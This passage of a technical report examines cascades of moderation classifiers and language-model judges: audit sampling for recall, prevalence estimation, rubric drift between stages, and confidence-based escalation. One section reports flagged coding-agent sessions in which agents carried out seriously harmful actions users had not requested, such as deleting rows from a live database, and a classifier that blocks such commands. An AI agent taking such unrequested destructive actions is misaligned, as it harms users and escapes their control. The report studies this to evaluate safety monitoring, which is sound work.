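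Bi, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Pseudo-Labeling for Pre-Ranking with LLMs*, point out that training on the later stage's scores passes on the same bias, because the ranking model also learned from displayed items. Their team at Alibaba had a language model predict each user's interests and labelled undisplayed products by their similarity to those predictions. This raised the click rate by 3.07% in a live test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network*, instead trained all the stages together on samples from every stage, aiming to get the right items through the whole chain. On a live advertising system, their method brought in 4.1% more revenue than an earlier method that also used samples from every stage.

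The same remedy could reduce criterion drift in a moderation cascade, provided the later stage also judges some of the posts that the first stage cleared. But the first stage would learn the later stage's criterion even if it were wrong, which was also the danger on the health platform. The stages would then agree, so there would be one fewer sign of a problem.

### A random audit

The direct way to estimate recall is to examine a random sample of what the first stage cleared. In the moderation example, it cleared 975,000 of the 1,000,000 posts. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of these, chosen at random, and find 4 violations. That is a rate of 0.2%, which implies about 1,950 missed violations among the 975,000. Estimated recall is

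5,000 / (5,000 + 1,950) ≈ 72%.

The uncertainty is large because each violation in the sample stands for almost 490 others. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding 4 violations in 2,000 posts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.51%. The number of missed violations could therefore be between 530 and 5,000, and recall could be between about 50% and 90%.

Webber (*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, 2012) studied this calculation for searches of legal documents, where lawyers must show that they have found nearly everything relevant. The confidence interval for recall is lopsided, so the common practice of adding and subtracting the same margin often misstates it. Recall estimates can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25%, but estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents average 31%.

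Small samples are especially misleading when they contain no violations. If reviewers had found none in the 2,000 posts, estimated recall would have been 100%. But with a miss rate of 0.15%, a sample of that size would contain no violations one time in 20, even though the cascade would have missed over 1,400 and its recall would be 77%. Webber notes that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to take a small sample, because it is less likely to include something they missed.

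A larger audit narrows the range but takes much more reading. If reviewers read 20,000 posts and found 40 violations, the estimate would still be 72% and the range would shrink to about 65–78%. They would then have read almost as many posts as the 25,000 that the cascade had flagged.

### Whose rubric the audit uses

A larger sample would not settle which rubric the auditors should apply. Suppose the 5,000 confirmed violations come from reviewers who, like those on the health platform, remove only false statements about medicine. If the auditors apply the same rubric, they find 4 violations and estimate recall at 72%.

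Now suppose they reread the same 2,000 posts and ask whether a reader could come to serious harm. They find 10 violations, which implies 4,875 among all the unflagged posts. They must also apply the new rubric to the flagged posts. Suppose all 5,000 confirmed posts still count as violations, along with 1,000 of the 20,000 that the reviewers had cleared. That makes 10,875 violations in total. The first stage flagged 6,000 of them, a recall of 55%, and the whole cascade removed 5,000, or 46%. Recall fell from 72% to 46% although the posts, the filter and the audit sample stayed the same.

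Sandoval and Topcu measured an effect of this kind on real classifiers. They added a clause to a written safety policy that prohibits an assistant from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing explicitly harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers that had never learned this rule had recall about 12 points lower on the new clause than on the clauses they had learned. A third classifier, whose training covered the rule, caught 91% of such cases, so whether the new clause created a blind spot depended on which classifier came first.

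They also trained probes to find missed items without rereading everything. Separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts predicted when each classifier's verdict would conflict with the policy. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes recovered between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had cleared. The probes need labelled examples of both kinds of verdict, so an operator must first examine some of the cleared items.

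An audit can also give a false result if it uses a different standard of review from the cascade. A platform might pay experts to judge flagged posts but use a cheap model for the audit sample. In medicine, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a screening test look more accurate than it is. In a cascade, the estimate of misses would leave out any violations that the cheap model overlooked.

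### A comparison of flagged sessions

Selection by an early stage can also distort a comparison between two systems. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve each risky action or let a classifier decide in "auto mode". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm graded 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, counted as serious. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

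The figures describe only flagged sessions. To compare the two modes overall, we would also need to know how often the pipeline flags sessions in each, which the article does not report. The following table uses invented rates to show how much they could affect the comparison.

| Manual sessions flagged | Auto sessions flagged | Flagged harmful sessions per 100,000, manual | Flagged harmful sessions per 100,000, auto |
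|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63 | 24 |
| 2% | 1% | 126 | 24 |
| 1% | 3% | 63 | 72 |

If the pipeline flags both modes equally often, manual sessions are 2.6 times as likely as auto-mode sessions to be both flagged and seriously harmful. If it flags manual sessions twice as often, the ratio rises to 5.3. If it flags auto-mode sessions three times as often, they become slightly more likely than manual sessions to be both. The flagging rates could well differ, since auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption, and longer sessions contain more actions that might trigger a flag. Even with the true rates, the comparison would leave out harmful sessions that the pipeline did not flag. TikTok's evaluation of moderation has the same limitation because it uses already filtered videos.

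Anthropic presents the comparison as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. A separate experiment in the same article supports that conclusion better because it avoids the selection problem. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in which the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The experimenters therefore knew how many dangerous commands there were to catch. The testers rejected 13.6% of them, and auto mode blocked 89%. However, planted items measure recall only for the kinds of violation that someone thought to plant, and the testers were not working on their own projects.

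### How Pinterest samples without a gate

Random audits are inefficient when violations are rare, because reviewers spend most of their time on harmless items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method, which the image-sharing platform Pinterest has used daily for over a year to estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to content violating a given policy. User reports are a poor substitute because many users do not report harmful content, and Pinterest found only a weak correlation across policies between prevalence and confirmed reports.

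The method starts with risk scores from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement. These scores affect an item's chance of entering the sample but never exclude it. In the usual settings, an item's weight is

w = C × (s + ε),

where C is its number of views that day, s is its risk score and ε is a small positive number. An item with no score receives a typical one, such as the day's median. The chance of picking an item in a single draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Every item with at least one view can therefore enter the sample, even if the enforcement models consider it harmless.

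Next, a language model labels each sampled item according to the written policy. The final step corrects for the uneven sampling by dividing each item's contribution by its chance of selection. If two posts have the same number of views and the first has eight times the chance of selection, each appearance of the first in the sample counts for one-eighth as much. The estimate is

prevalence = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p),

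where the sums run over the sampled items, p is an item's selection chance, and Y is 1 if it violates the policy and 0 if not. This correction would be impossible behind a gate, where the selection chance of an unflagged item is zero.

In production, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. The risk scores need not be accurate. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded them in a simulation, the range of uncertainty became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. Relying too heavily on the scores can also increase uncertainty. When they raised the scores to the fourth power, the range became almost three times as wide, because a few low-risk items with enormous weights dominated the result.

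Reweighting corrects the sampling but not the labels. If the labelling model has recall r and false-positive rate f, the measured prevalence is rθ + f(1 − θ), where θ is the true prevalence. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists published in 1978:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

The false-positive rate matters most when violations are rare. If 1,000 of a million views (0.1%) go to violating content, a labelling model with 90% recall finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000 views, it adds 999 false positives, and measured prevalence becomes 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. The missed violations alone would have lowered the estimate by only 10%. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the formula when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. It also retests the labelling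 model on expert-labelled posts, which serve much like an anchor set.

Many of these false positives may reflect differences in criteria. Pinterest's experts typically find that the posts come close to what the policy forbids. The company counts them as errors because it wants the measurement to follow the written policy strictly, and it uses them to tighten the labelling model's instructions.

The correction would also change the estimates from the moderation audit above. If the auditors have 90% recall and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless posts, about 2 of the 4 violations they found are probably false alarms. The correction lowers the estimated miss rate from 0.2% to about 0.11%, or 1,085 missed violations, and raises estimated recall from 72% to 82%.

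Such a correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the formula for language model judges, with error rates estimated from human-labelled examples. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction can mislead when those examples come from a different set of items. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large distinguished right from wrong answers moderately well for one model and barely at all for another. Its recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

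An auditor's error rates on flagged items may not hold for the unflagged items it checks, where violations are rarer and may be harder to recognize. A cascade operator faces a similar temptation to estimate them from flagged items, because those already have careful labels and using them would take little extra work. Pinterest instead has people check a random part of the same sample that the model labels, and weights their results in the same way.

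## Experiments on whether judges apply the criterion they are given

Giving every stage the same rubric may not prevent criterion drift, because judges can apply the same rubric differently. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four low-cost judges the same safety policy and the same records of software agents at work. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on 88% of the records, but GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on only 63%. The researchers deliberately included many borderline records, so agreement on ordinary traffic would probably be higher.

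Such figures do not show whether a judge misread the policy or the record. Other experiments therefore keep the item fixed, change the rubric, and check whether the verdict changes as it should.

### Reversed rubrics

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge reverses its verdict when the criterion is reversed. They used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with grading criteria written by clinicians. Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, and Mistral-7B rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite. The only judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It reversed its verdict, as it should have, in 16.8% of pairs of original and reversed criteria for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

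In nearly all the failures, the judge returned "not met" for both a criterion and its reversal. This happened in 82.4% of Gemma's pairs and 64.7% of Llama's. Some of these verdicts may be correct. If a criterion asks for the right dose of a drug and its reversal asks for a wrong dose, an answer that mentions no dose meets neither. The researchers checked by hand that the reversals had the intended meaning, but that does not guarantee that every answer met exactly one of the two.

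In a companion experiment, the criterion stayed the same, and Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet it and another to violate it. The judge graded both answers correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, graded both incorrectly in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in 25%. A judge this weak may fail on reversed criteria because it grades badly in general, rather than because it applies a different criterion.

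Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria without the answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 80–88%, where guessing would give 50%. The judge may be reacting to the wording of a criterion, but some criteria are also harder to meet than others, and the classifier may have learned which ones.

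If this judge had been used as a filter that passed on only the answers it found to meet the criterion, it would have stopped at least 82% of Gemma's answers under either wording, so rewriting its rubric to match a later stage's would have changed little.

### Stricter, looser and reworded policies

The judges that Weng and colleagues tested responded much better to a change of policy. The researchers wrote two versions of a policy covering the same risks, a strict one with phrases such as "any violation" and a lenient one with phrases such as "clear and significant violations". Each judge applied both to 200 records. Across the four low-cost judges and a frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol, 516 verdicts changed, and all but one went from "unsafe" under the strict policy to "safe" under the lenient one.

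However, the same edit changed 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. A platform that relaxed its policy and updated both stages on the same day could therefore create drift between them, even though both moved in the right direction. Weng and colleagues tested whether verdicts changed in the right direction, but not whether each judge changed the right number of them.

Edits that preserve a policy's meaning can also shift verdicts. Three annotators confirmed that the reworded policies were equivalent to the original, and the researchers subtracted the changes seen when they reran the same prompt. Moving exceptions into a separate section at the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Rearranging the sentences changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Verdicts changed on largely different records from one judge to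 another. An engineer who shortens or reorders a rubric to suit a small front-stage model could therefore introduce drift without changing any rule.

### Offensive wording, hostile intent and usable instructions

Moderation datasets often combine several concerns in one "unsafe" label, so a judge can match the labels without applying the particular criterion in its rubric. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, separated three criteria:

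- **Appearance** covers offensive wording, unless it is mild, joking or quoted.
- **Intention** covers the author's hostile aims.
- **Demonstration** covers methods or details that a reader could copy.

Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro applied one criterion at a time to texts from four datasets. To obtain the correct labels, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score each text on six features, then used fixed rules to turn the scores into a verdict for each criterion. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority verdict of five human annotators matched these labels 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration.

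All four judges caught most offensive wording, with recall between 79% and 96%, but they also flagged many jokes, quotations and mild remarks. They had more trouble with intent. On a set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall was 92% on the original mixed labels but 25% on intention, and GPT-5.2's recall fell from 92% to 33%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on intention was still 92%, because few of the comments counted as hostile. The recall figures on intention need caution because a modest number of wrong labels could make up a large part of such a small group.

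In a gate, a later stage could clear the flagged jokes but could not recover the missed hostile comments. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a gate with Gemini 2.5 Pro as its first stage would lose three-quarters of the hostile comments, even if both stages used the same intention rubric.

Judges also confused intention with demonstration. When the two criteria called for different verdicts on the same text, judges got both right 6–53% of the time, depending on the judge and dataset. One user asked how to kill someone and get away with it. The message shows hostile intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama-3.1-70B flagged it under both criteria. If a platform added a demonstration stage to clear hostile messages that contain no instructions, this judge would often still flag them for their hostility.

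### Criteria judged together or one at a time

A judge can apply a whole rubric in one call or make a separate call for each criterion. The single call takes less compute, so it suits an early stage. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two procedures using the same judge, answers and criteria. On HealthBench answers with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. This is close to what independent disagreements would produce, since ten verdicts that each match 88.7% of the time would all match 30% of the time. Random variation explains little of the disagreement between procedures, because repeated runs of the same procedure agreed at least 98% of the time.

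The effect grew with the number of criteria. On science questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's joint and separate scores differed by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed the scores. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for comprehension and 3 for factual support when it judged the two criteria separately. When it judged them together, comprehension rose to 4 and factual support fell to 2, so the change did not show in their sum.

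Human raters also mix criteria. In the halo effect, a rater's general impression of a piece of work influences the scores for its separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 language model judges. When the researchers calibrated human and model scores together on two sets of essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. A person at the last stage of a cascade may therefore not judge each criterion independently.

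If Qwen3-32B judged both stages of a cascade, with all the criteria in one call at the first stage and a separate call for each criterion at the second, about 11% of its verdicts would differ between the stages despite the identical rubric. These differences would not necessarily be corrections, because separate calls are not always more accurate. Compared with combined calls, separate calls agreed with GPT-4.1's verdicts slightly more often for Qwen3-32B (83.0% against 81.5%) but less often for Qwen3-8B (72.9% against 77.3%).

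Rao and Callison-Burch recommend one call per criterion to keep the criteria from influencing one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this recommendation on three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging all the criteria in one call. Accuracy against human labels differed significantly in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and separate calls were more accurate in two of those and less accurate in the other two.

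Two grading procedures can be similarly accurate overall and still give different verdicts on many submissions. Of 1,021 submissions, GPT-5.6 Luna graded 214 more accurately with separate calls and 236 more accurately with a single call. Some of these differences are ordinary variation between runs. On essays by language learners, however, its grades averaged 0.23 levels higher when it read the whole rubric at once, which suggests a more lenient standard. Using the same procedure at every stage may matter more for preventing drift than which procedure is used.

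Training can also bring joint scores closer to separate ones. The interference study trained judges to reason about each criterion in a joint call as they would in a separate call. For Qwen3-8B, the share of science answers on which every score matched rose from 22% to 59%. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, the share stayed at 36%.

### Criteria that conflict

A shared rubric may not determine which answer is better when its criteria conflict, as when one answer is more complete and the other more concise. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* used a benchmark called TradeoffBench to test how judges handle such cases.

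In its main experiment, judges received an explicit rule that an answer wins only if it is better on at least one of five criteria and worse on none. In a conflict, where each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to return "underdetermined", without weighing the criteria or counting which answer met more of them. The judges also received the correct result for each criterion, so they did not have to assess the answers themselves. Six open-weight models with reasoning switched off were correct on all 2,855 cases without a conflict. On the 1,345 conflicts, they still picked a winner at rates ranging from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

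Reasoning almost eliminated these violations. In a related test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. The frontier model GPT-6.1-sol also followed the rule when it had to read the answers itself, picking no winner in any of 400 judgments of conflicting pairs. But when the rubric left the trade-off open, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it did not state the trade-off it had made. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

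If the first judge in a confidence cascade confidently picks a winner, a second judge instructed to defer on conflicts never receives the pair, and the rubric's owner does not learn that the rubric has a gap. Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets a judge return "cannot assess", which could trigger escalation. But when the three newer models judged criteria separately, they used this option or its equivalent in fewer than 1% of 5,003 verdicts.

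An explicit tie-breaking rule settles how to combine the criteria, but stages that share the rule can still reach different verdicts if they score the criteria differently. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* includes 23 pairs of answers on which four human raters all found the same conflict between criteria. GPT-6.1-sol judged these pairs in both orders under the explicit rule and picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. In all 16, it had scored the criteria differently from the raters and found no conflict, so its winner followed from its own scores.

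People's scores differ in the same way. The researchers applied the rule by computer to human ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The rule's winner contradicted a rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when the rule used that rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average of three other raters' scores. Two stages can therefore reach opposite verdicts even if they share a rubric and a tie-breaking rule and follow the rule perfectly.

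### Differences between topics and languages

The amount of disagreement also depends on the topic. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges the same yes-or-no questions about chatbot responses in English and five other languages. One set of 300 responses concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another of 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms.

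The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha for whether a response was safe ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 across languages for violence and similar harms. For regulated advice it ranged from −0.04 to −0.01, although the judges' verdicts matched 74–79% of the time. Verdicts often match by chance when one answer dominates. For example, two judges that each labelled a random 90% of responses "safe" would agree 82% of the time.

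Differences in criteria explain part of the disagreement. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. As on the health platform, a gate that ran a more lenient judge first would rarely pass these responses to Claude Haiku 4.5, and a gate that ran Claude Haiku 4.5 first would record most of its flags as false alarms.

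Agreement was higher on questions about visible features, such as whether the chatbot had refused to answer, where alpha was at least 0.89 for violence and similar harms. Rubrics that ask about specific features may therefore produce less drift than rubrics that ask a general question about safety.

Language can change a single judge's standard as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one response unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it also lacked them. A cascade that translates posts for only one stage could therefore apply different standards even if every stage uses the same model.

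### How far the results apply to stronger judges

Much of the most alarming evidence comes from small models. In an earlier comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the reference labels for chatbot conversations, GPT-5.4-nano matched 51.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B matched 19.4%, which was no better than chance. The choice of judge affected agreement far more than precautions such as shuffling the answer options or giving examples. The rubric-reversal results for Qwen2.5-7B are therefore weak evidence about frontier models.

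At least one stronger model seems less sensitive to wording. Equivalent rewordings changed GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts no more often than repeating the same prompt, which changed 6.3% of them. Weng and colleagues classify 31% of all the model's verdict changes as unreasonable because they occurred on clear-cut records under equivalent policies. But since rewording caused no extra changes overall, these are probably random execution errors, which averaging repeated verdicts could reduce.

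GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more accurate overall than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but they had lower recall on hostile intent in online comments. Even a more capable model cannot determine which trade-off a rubric's owner wanted if the rubric does not specify it.

Results on small judges also remain relevant because cascades usually place small models at the front.

### Testing the stages against each other

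Operators can test each judge before adding it to a cascade. In Weng and colleagues' method, the tester first runs the same prompt several times to measure random variation. The tester then rewords the policy without changing its meaning, which should not change verdicts beyond that variation, and finally makes the policy more lenient, which should change verdicts in the expected direction. Both kinds of edit are necessary because a judge that ignored its policy would pass the rewording test, and a judge that reacted to every edit might appear to respond well to a real change. Weng and colleagues used eight calls per item for the repeated runs and rewordings, or 1,600 calls for 200 items.

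A reversed rubric is a sharper test if the new criterion is the exact negation of the old one. For example, "the answer states the correct dose" should become "the answer does not state the correct dose". Every answer meets exactly one of these criteria, so a judge that rejects the same answer under both must have made a mistake.

Two stages can pass these tests and still apply different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both shifted in the right direction under the lenient policy, but by very different amounts. To find such differences, an operator needs to run both stages on the same random sample, including items the first stage would normally clear, and have people read the cases where the two stages disagree. The operator should repeat the comparison whenever a model or rubric changes.

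## Experiments with cascades of language model judges

Tests of single judges can show how far apart two stages' standards are, but not what a cascade gains or loses from the difference. A few experiments have compared a whole cascade's verdicts with human labels or known correct answers. They use confidence cascades in which every judge gets the same instructions, so they show how much a second stage contributes when its rubric is the same as the first's.

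### A guarantee of agreement with people

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a method that later work builds on. A judge compares two answers and picks the one it expects people to prefer. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge. If the last judge is also unsure, the pair gets no verdict. The method guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with people, such as 90%, on the pairs that do get a verdict.

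This requires a confidence score that tracks human agreement. The probability that a model assigns to its own verdict is usually too high, so Jung and colleagues instead use "simulated annotators", a method that prompts the judge five times, each time with five example preferences from a different human annotator, and averages the resulting probabilities. If the judge gives answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, it picks A with a confidence of 0.7.

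When GPT-4-turbo judged chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.22 to 0.10. Imitating real people explains little of that improvement, because the gap still fell to 0.11 when the researchers attached random preferences to the examples. The real preferences mattered more on summaries, where the gap fell from 0.20 to 0.08 with random preferences and to 0.04 with real ones.

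The researchers set the threshold using 500 pairs with human labels. They start with a very strict threshold, count how often the judge's confident verdicts disagree with the labels, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. They then lower the threshold step by step and stop before the upper limit exceeds the rate the user allows.

Suppose the user allows 10% disagreement and accepts a 10% risk that the calibration sample is misleading. A threshold that keeps 150 pairs with 9 disagreements is strict enough, because the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit on the true rate is about 9.3%. A looser threshold that keeps 250 pairs with 20 disagreements fails, because the observed rate is 8% but the upper limit is about 10.7%.

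Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on 1,000 random splits of each dataset. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the cascade gave verdicts on 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of splits. GPT-4-turbo alone, with a threshold based on the observed rate without an upper limit, gave verdicts on 57.7% of pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the cascade gave verdicts on 63.2% of pairs, and only 17.5% of those verdicts came from GPT-4-turbo. When GPT-4-turbo judged every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

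The savings depend on the number of simulated annotators. In the chatbot test, the cascade with five annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one annotator, it cost about a third less than GPT-4-turbo, and coverage fell only to 60.9%. With a target of 80%, the one-annotator cascade covered 77.6% of pairs at about a fifth of GPT-4-turbo's cost.

The pairs without a verdict were also harder for people. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on these pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs that the cascade judged. A company that sends the unjudged pairs to human reviewers therefore gives them the cases in which personal standards matter most.

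### Choosing among many answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that the guarantee broke down when judges had to pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers, which is harder than comparing two. The method assumes that a judge's agreement with people rises with its confidence. With more candidates, the judge has to spread its probability over more answers, so its confidence can be a poor guide to that agreement.

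To measure this, the researchers calculated agreement at 20 confidence thresholds, then how often a stricter threshold gave lower agreement than a looser one. This rate is 0 if the order is perfect and about 0.5 if it is random. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, the rate rose from 0.14 with 5 candidates to 0.34 with 20. For Llama-3-8B on chatbot conversations with 20 candidates, it was 0.46, so confidence barely predicted agreement.

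Their solution splits each judge's decision into two steps. The judge first shortlists its highest-ranked answers. Calibration data determine how long the shortlist must be to include people's favourite answer 90% of the time. The judge then picks one answer from the shortlist if its score leads the runner-up's by more than a threshold, and otherwise escalates. The threshold comes from the same upper-limit calculation as in *Trust or Escalate*. If the shortlist contains the favourite 90% of the time and a confident choice from such a shortlist is right 90% of the time, overall agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

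With 10 candidates and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the one-step method met the 81% target in 72–79% of random splits, depending on the dataset, although it should have done so in at least 90%. The two-step method met the target in 95–97% of splits and raised coverage from 50–58% to 64–72%.

Adding more judges did not fix the one-step method. Five cascades using it on summaries met the target in only 64–68% of splits, while GPT-OSS-120B alone met it in 76%. A weaker judge with unreliable confidence scores keeps items it should escalate, so those items never reach the stronger judges. When every judge used the two-step method, the same cascades met the target in 91–94% of splits. The best cascade, which ran from Llama-3-8B through Llama-3-70B to GPT-OSS-120B, covered 81% of items, compared with 70% for GPT-OSS-120B alone. GPT-OSS-120B gave only 29% of that cascade's verdicts.

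The 81% guarantee assumes that the shortlist is no more likely to omit people's favourite when the judge is confident. This held in the researchers' data, but the calibration does not prove it, so an operator would need to check it on other tasks.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Both methods control how often a cascade agrees with people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch asked whether a cascade can also be more accurate than its best judge. They tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They added Decider in October 2026. The language model judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

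All the judges received the same 5,003 items, each a submission paired with one criterion, and the same criterion texts. The items came from nine panels, or samples, of human-labeled material, including chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies and essays by English learners. The decision models were about as accurate as the language models and much cheaper. Jev was significantly more accurate in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 4, while the language models cost 16 to 325 times as much.

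The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels with graded scales, for a total of 84. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these errors, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, only 50.3% would have done so. This baseline is the rate at which each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label, so it accounts for a shared tendency to grade too low. The language models repeated the Decider's most confident errors 86.5% of the time, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated Jev's errors 94.8% of the time.

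A confidence cascade keeps exactly these verdicts, and escalating them would have corrected almost none. The cascade can outperform its fallback judge only on items where it keeps a correct verdict from the first judge and the fallback would have been wrong. With Jev as the first judge, the best cascade on each graded panel had at most 14 such items.

Rao and Callison-Burch simulated the cascades from the recorded verdicts. With Jev first and the three original language models as fallbacks, the largest gain over the best single judge was 2.0 points in the main runs and 2.7 when the language models reasoned for longer. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same items they used for scoring. When they chose the thresholds on separate items, the largest gain in the main runs fell to 1.5 points, and the cascade was less accurate than the best single judge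 on six of the nine panels, by up to 7.3 points. Cascades that began with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points, partly because the Decider was the best single judge on most panels.

On seven panels, a cascade beginning with Jev was as accurate as the most accurate language model, at less than half its cost.

Every judge received the same written criteria, so differences between rubrics cannot explain the small gains. Matching the rubrics removes one source of criterion drift, but a second judge still adds little accuracy if it is wrong about the same items as the first.

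### Shared errors or a shared standard

An "error" in this study is any departure from the human label, so some shared errors may reflect a standard that the models share and the human raters do not. The essays by English learners are the clearest example. In the human labels, 36% of grades are in the top two levels, compared with at most 4% for Jev and each of the language models. Raising every model grade by one level increased accuracy from 13–30% to 47–60%, which would not have happened if the models' errors were scattered.

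The raters were trained and were grading school-age learners, for whom "some errors in grammar" may describe quite a good essay. The models had only the rubric's wording. In another panel, one criterion was whether a chatbot's reply made good use of a supplied fact, but in 18 cases no fact had been supplied. The raters marked the criterion as met in all 18, and Jev marked it as not met in 16. Both readings are defensible, and the rubric doesn't specify which to use.

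This explanation does not account for the Decider, which read the same essay rubric and matched the labels 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the two human raters matched each other (51.4%). The researchers could not explain this result. They also did not vary the wording of the criteria, which would have tested the explanation directly.

Disagreement among the raters may explain other repeated errors. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on graded panels with several raters, 62 were on items the raters disagreed on. But in a separate sample of 12 confident errors on medical chatbot replies, the physicians had been unanimous on 11. The language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with the 10 expected under independence.

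Giving two automated stages the same rubric can make them agree with each other while both differ from the people they are supposed to represent. If such a cascade sends its last few cases to human reviewers, the drift appears only at that final step.

### When a stronger judge helps

*JEV-as-a-Judge* reports better results with the same fast model and GPT-6 Astra as the fallback. On 350 difficult pairs of answers involving knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, Jev misjudged 75, and GPT-6 Astra judged 60 of those correctly. The researchers fixed a threshold in advance and applied it to 1,610 pairs, 270 from this difficult set and 1,340 from an easier one. The cascade was 93.4% accurate and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, which was 92.5% accurate.

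They also ran the cascade live on 570 pairs from two new workloads, where Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. The cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2%, but it had to escalate 74% of pairs to do so and therefore saved only a quarter of the cost.

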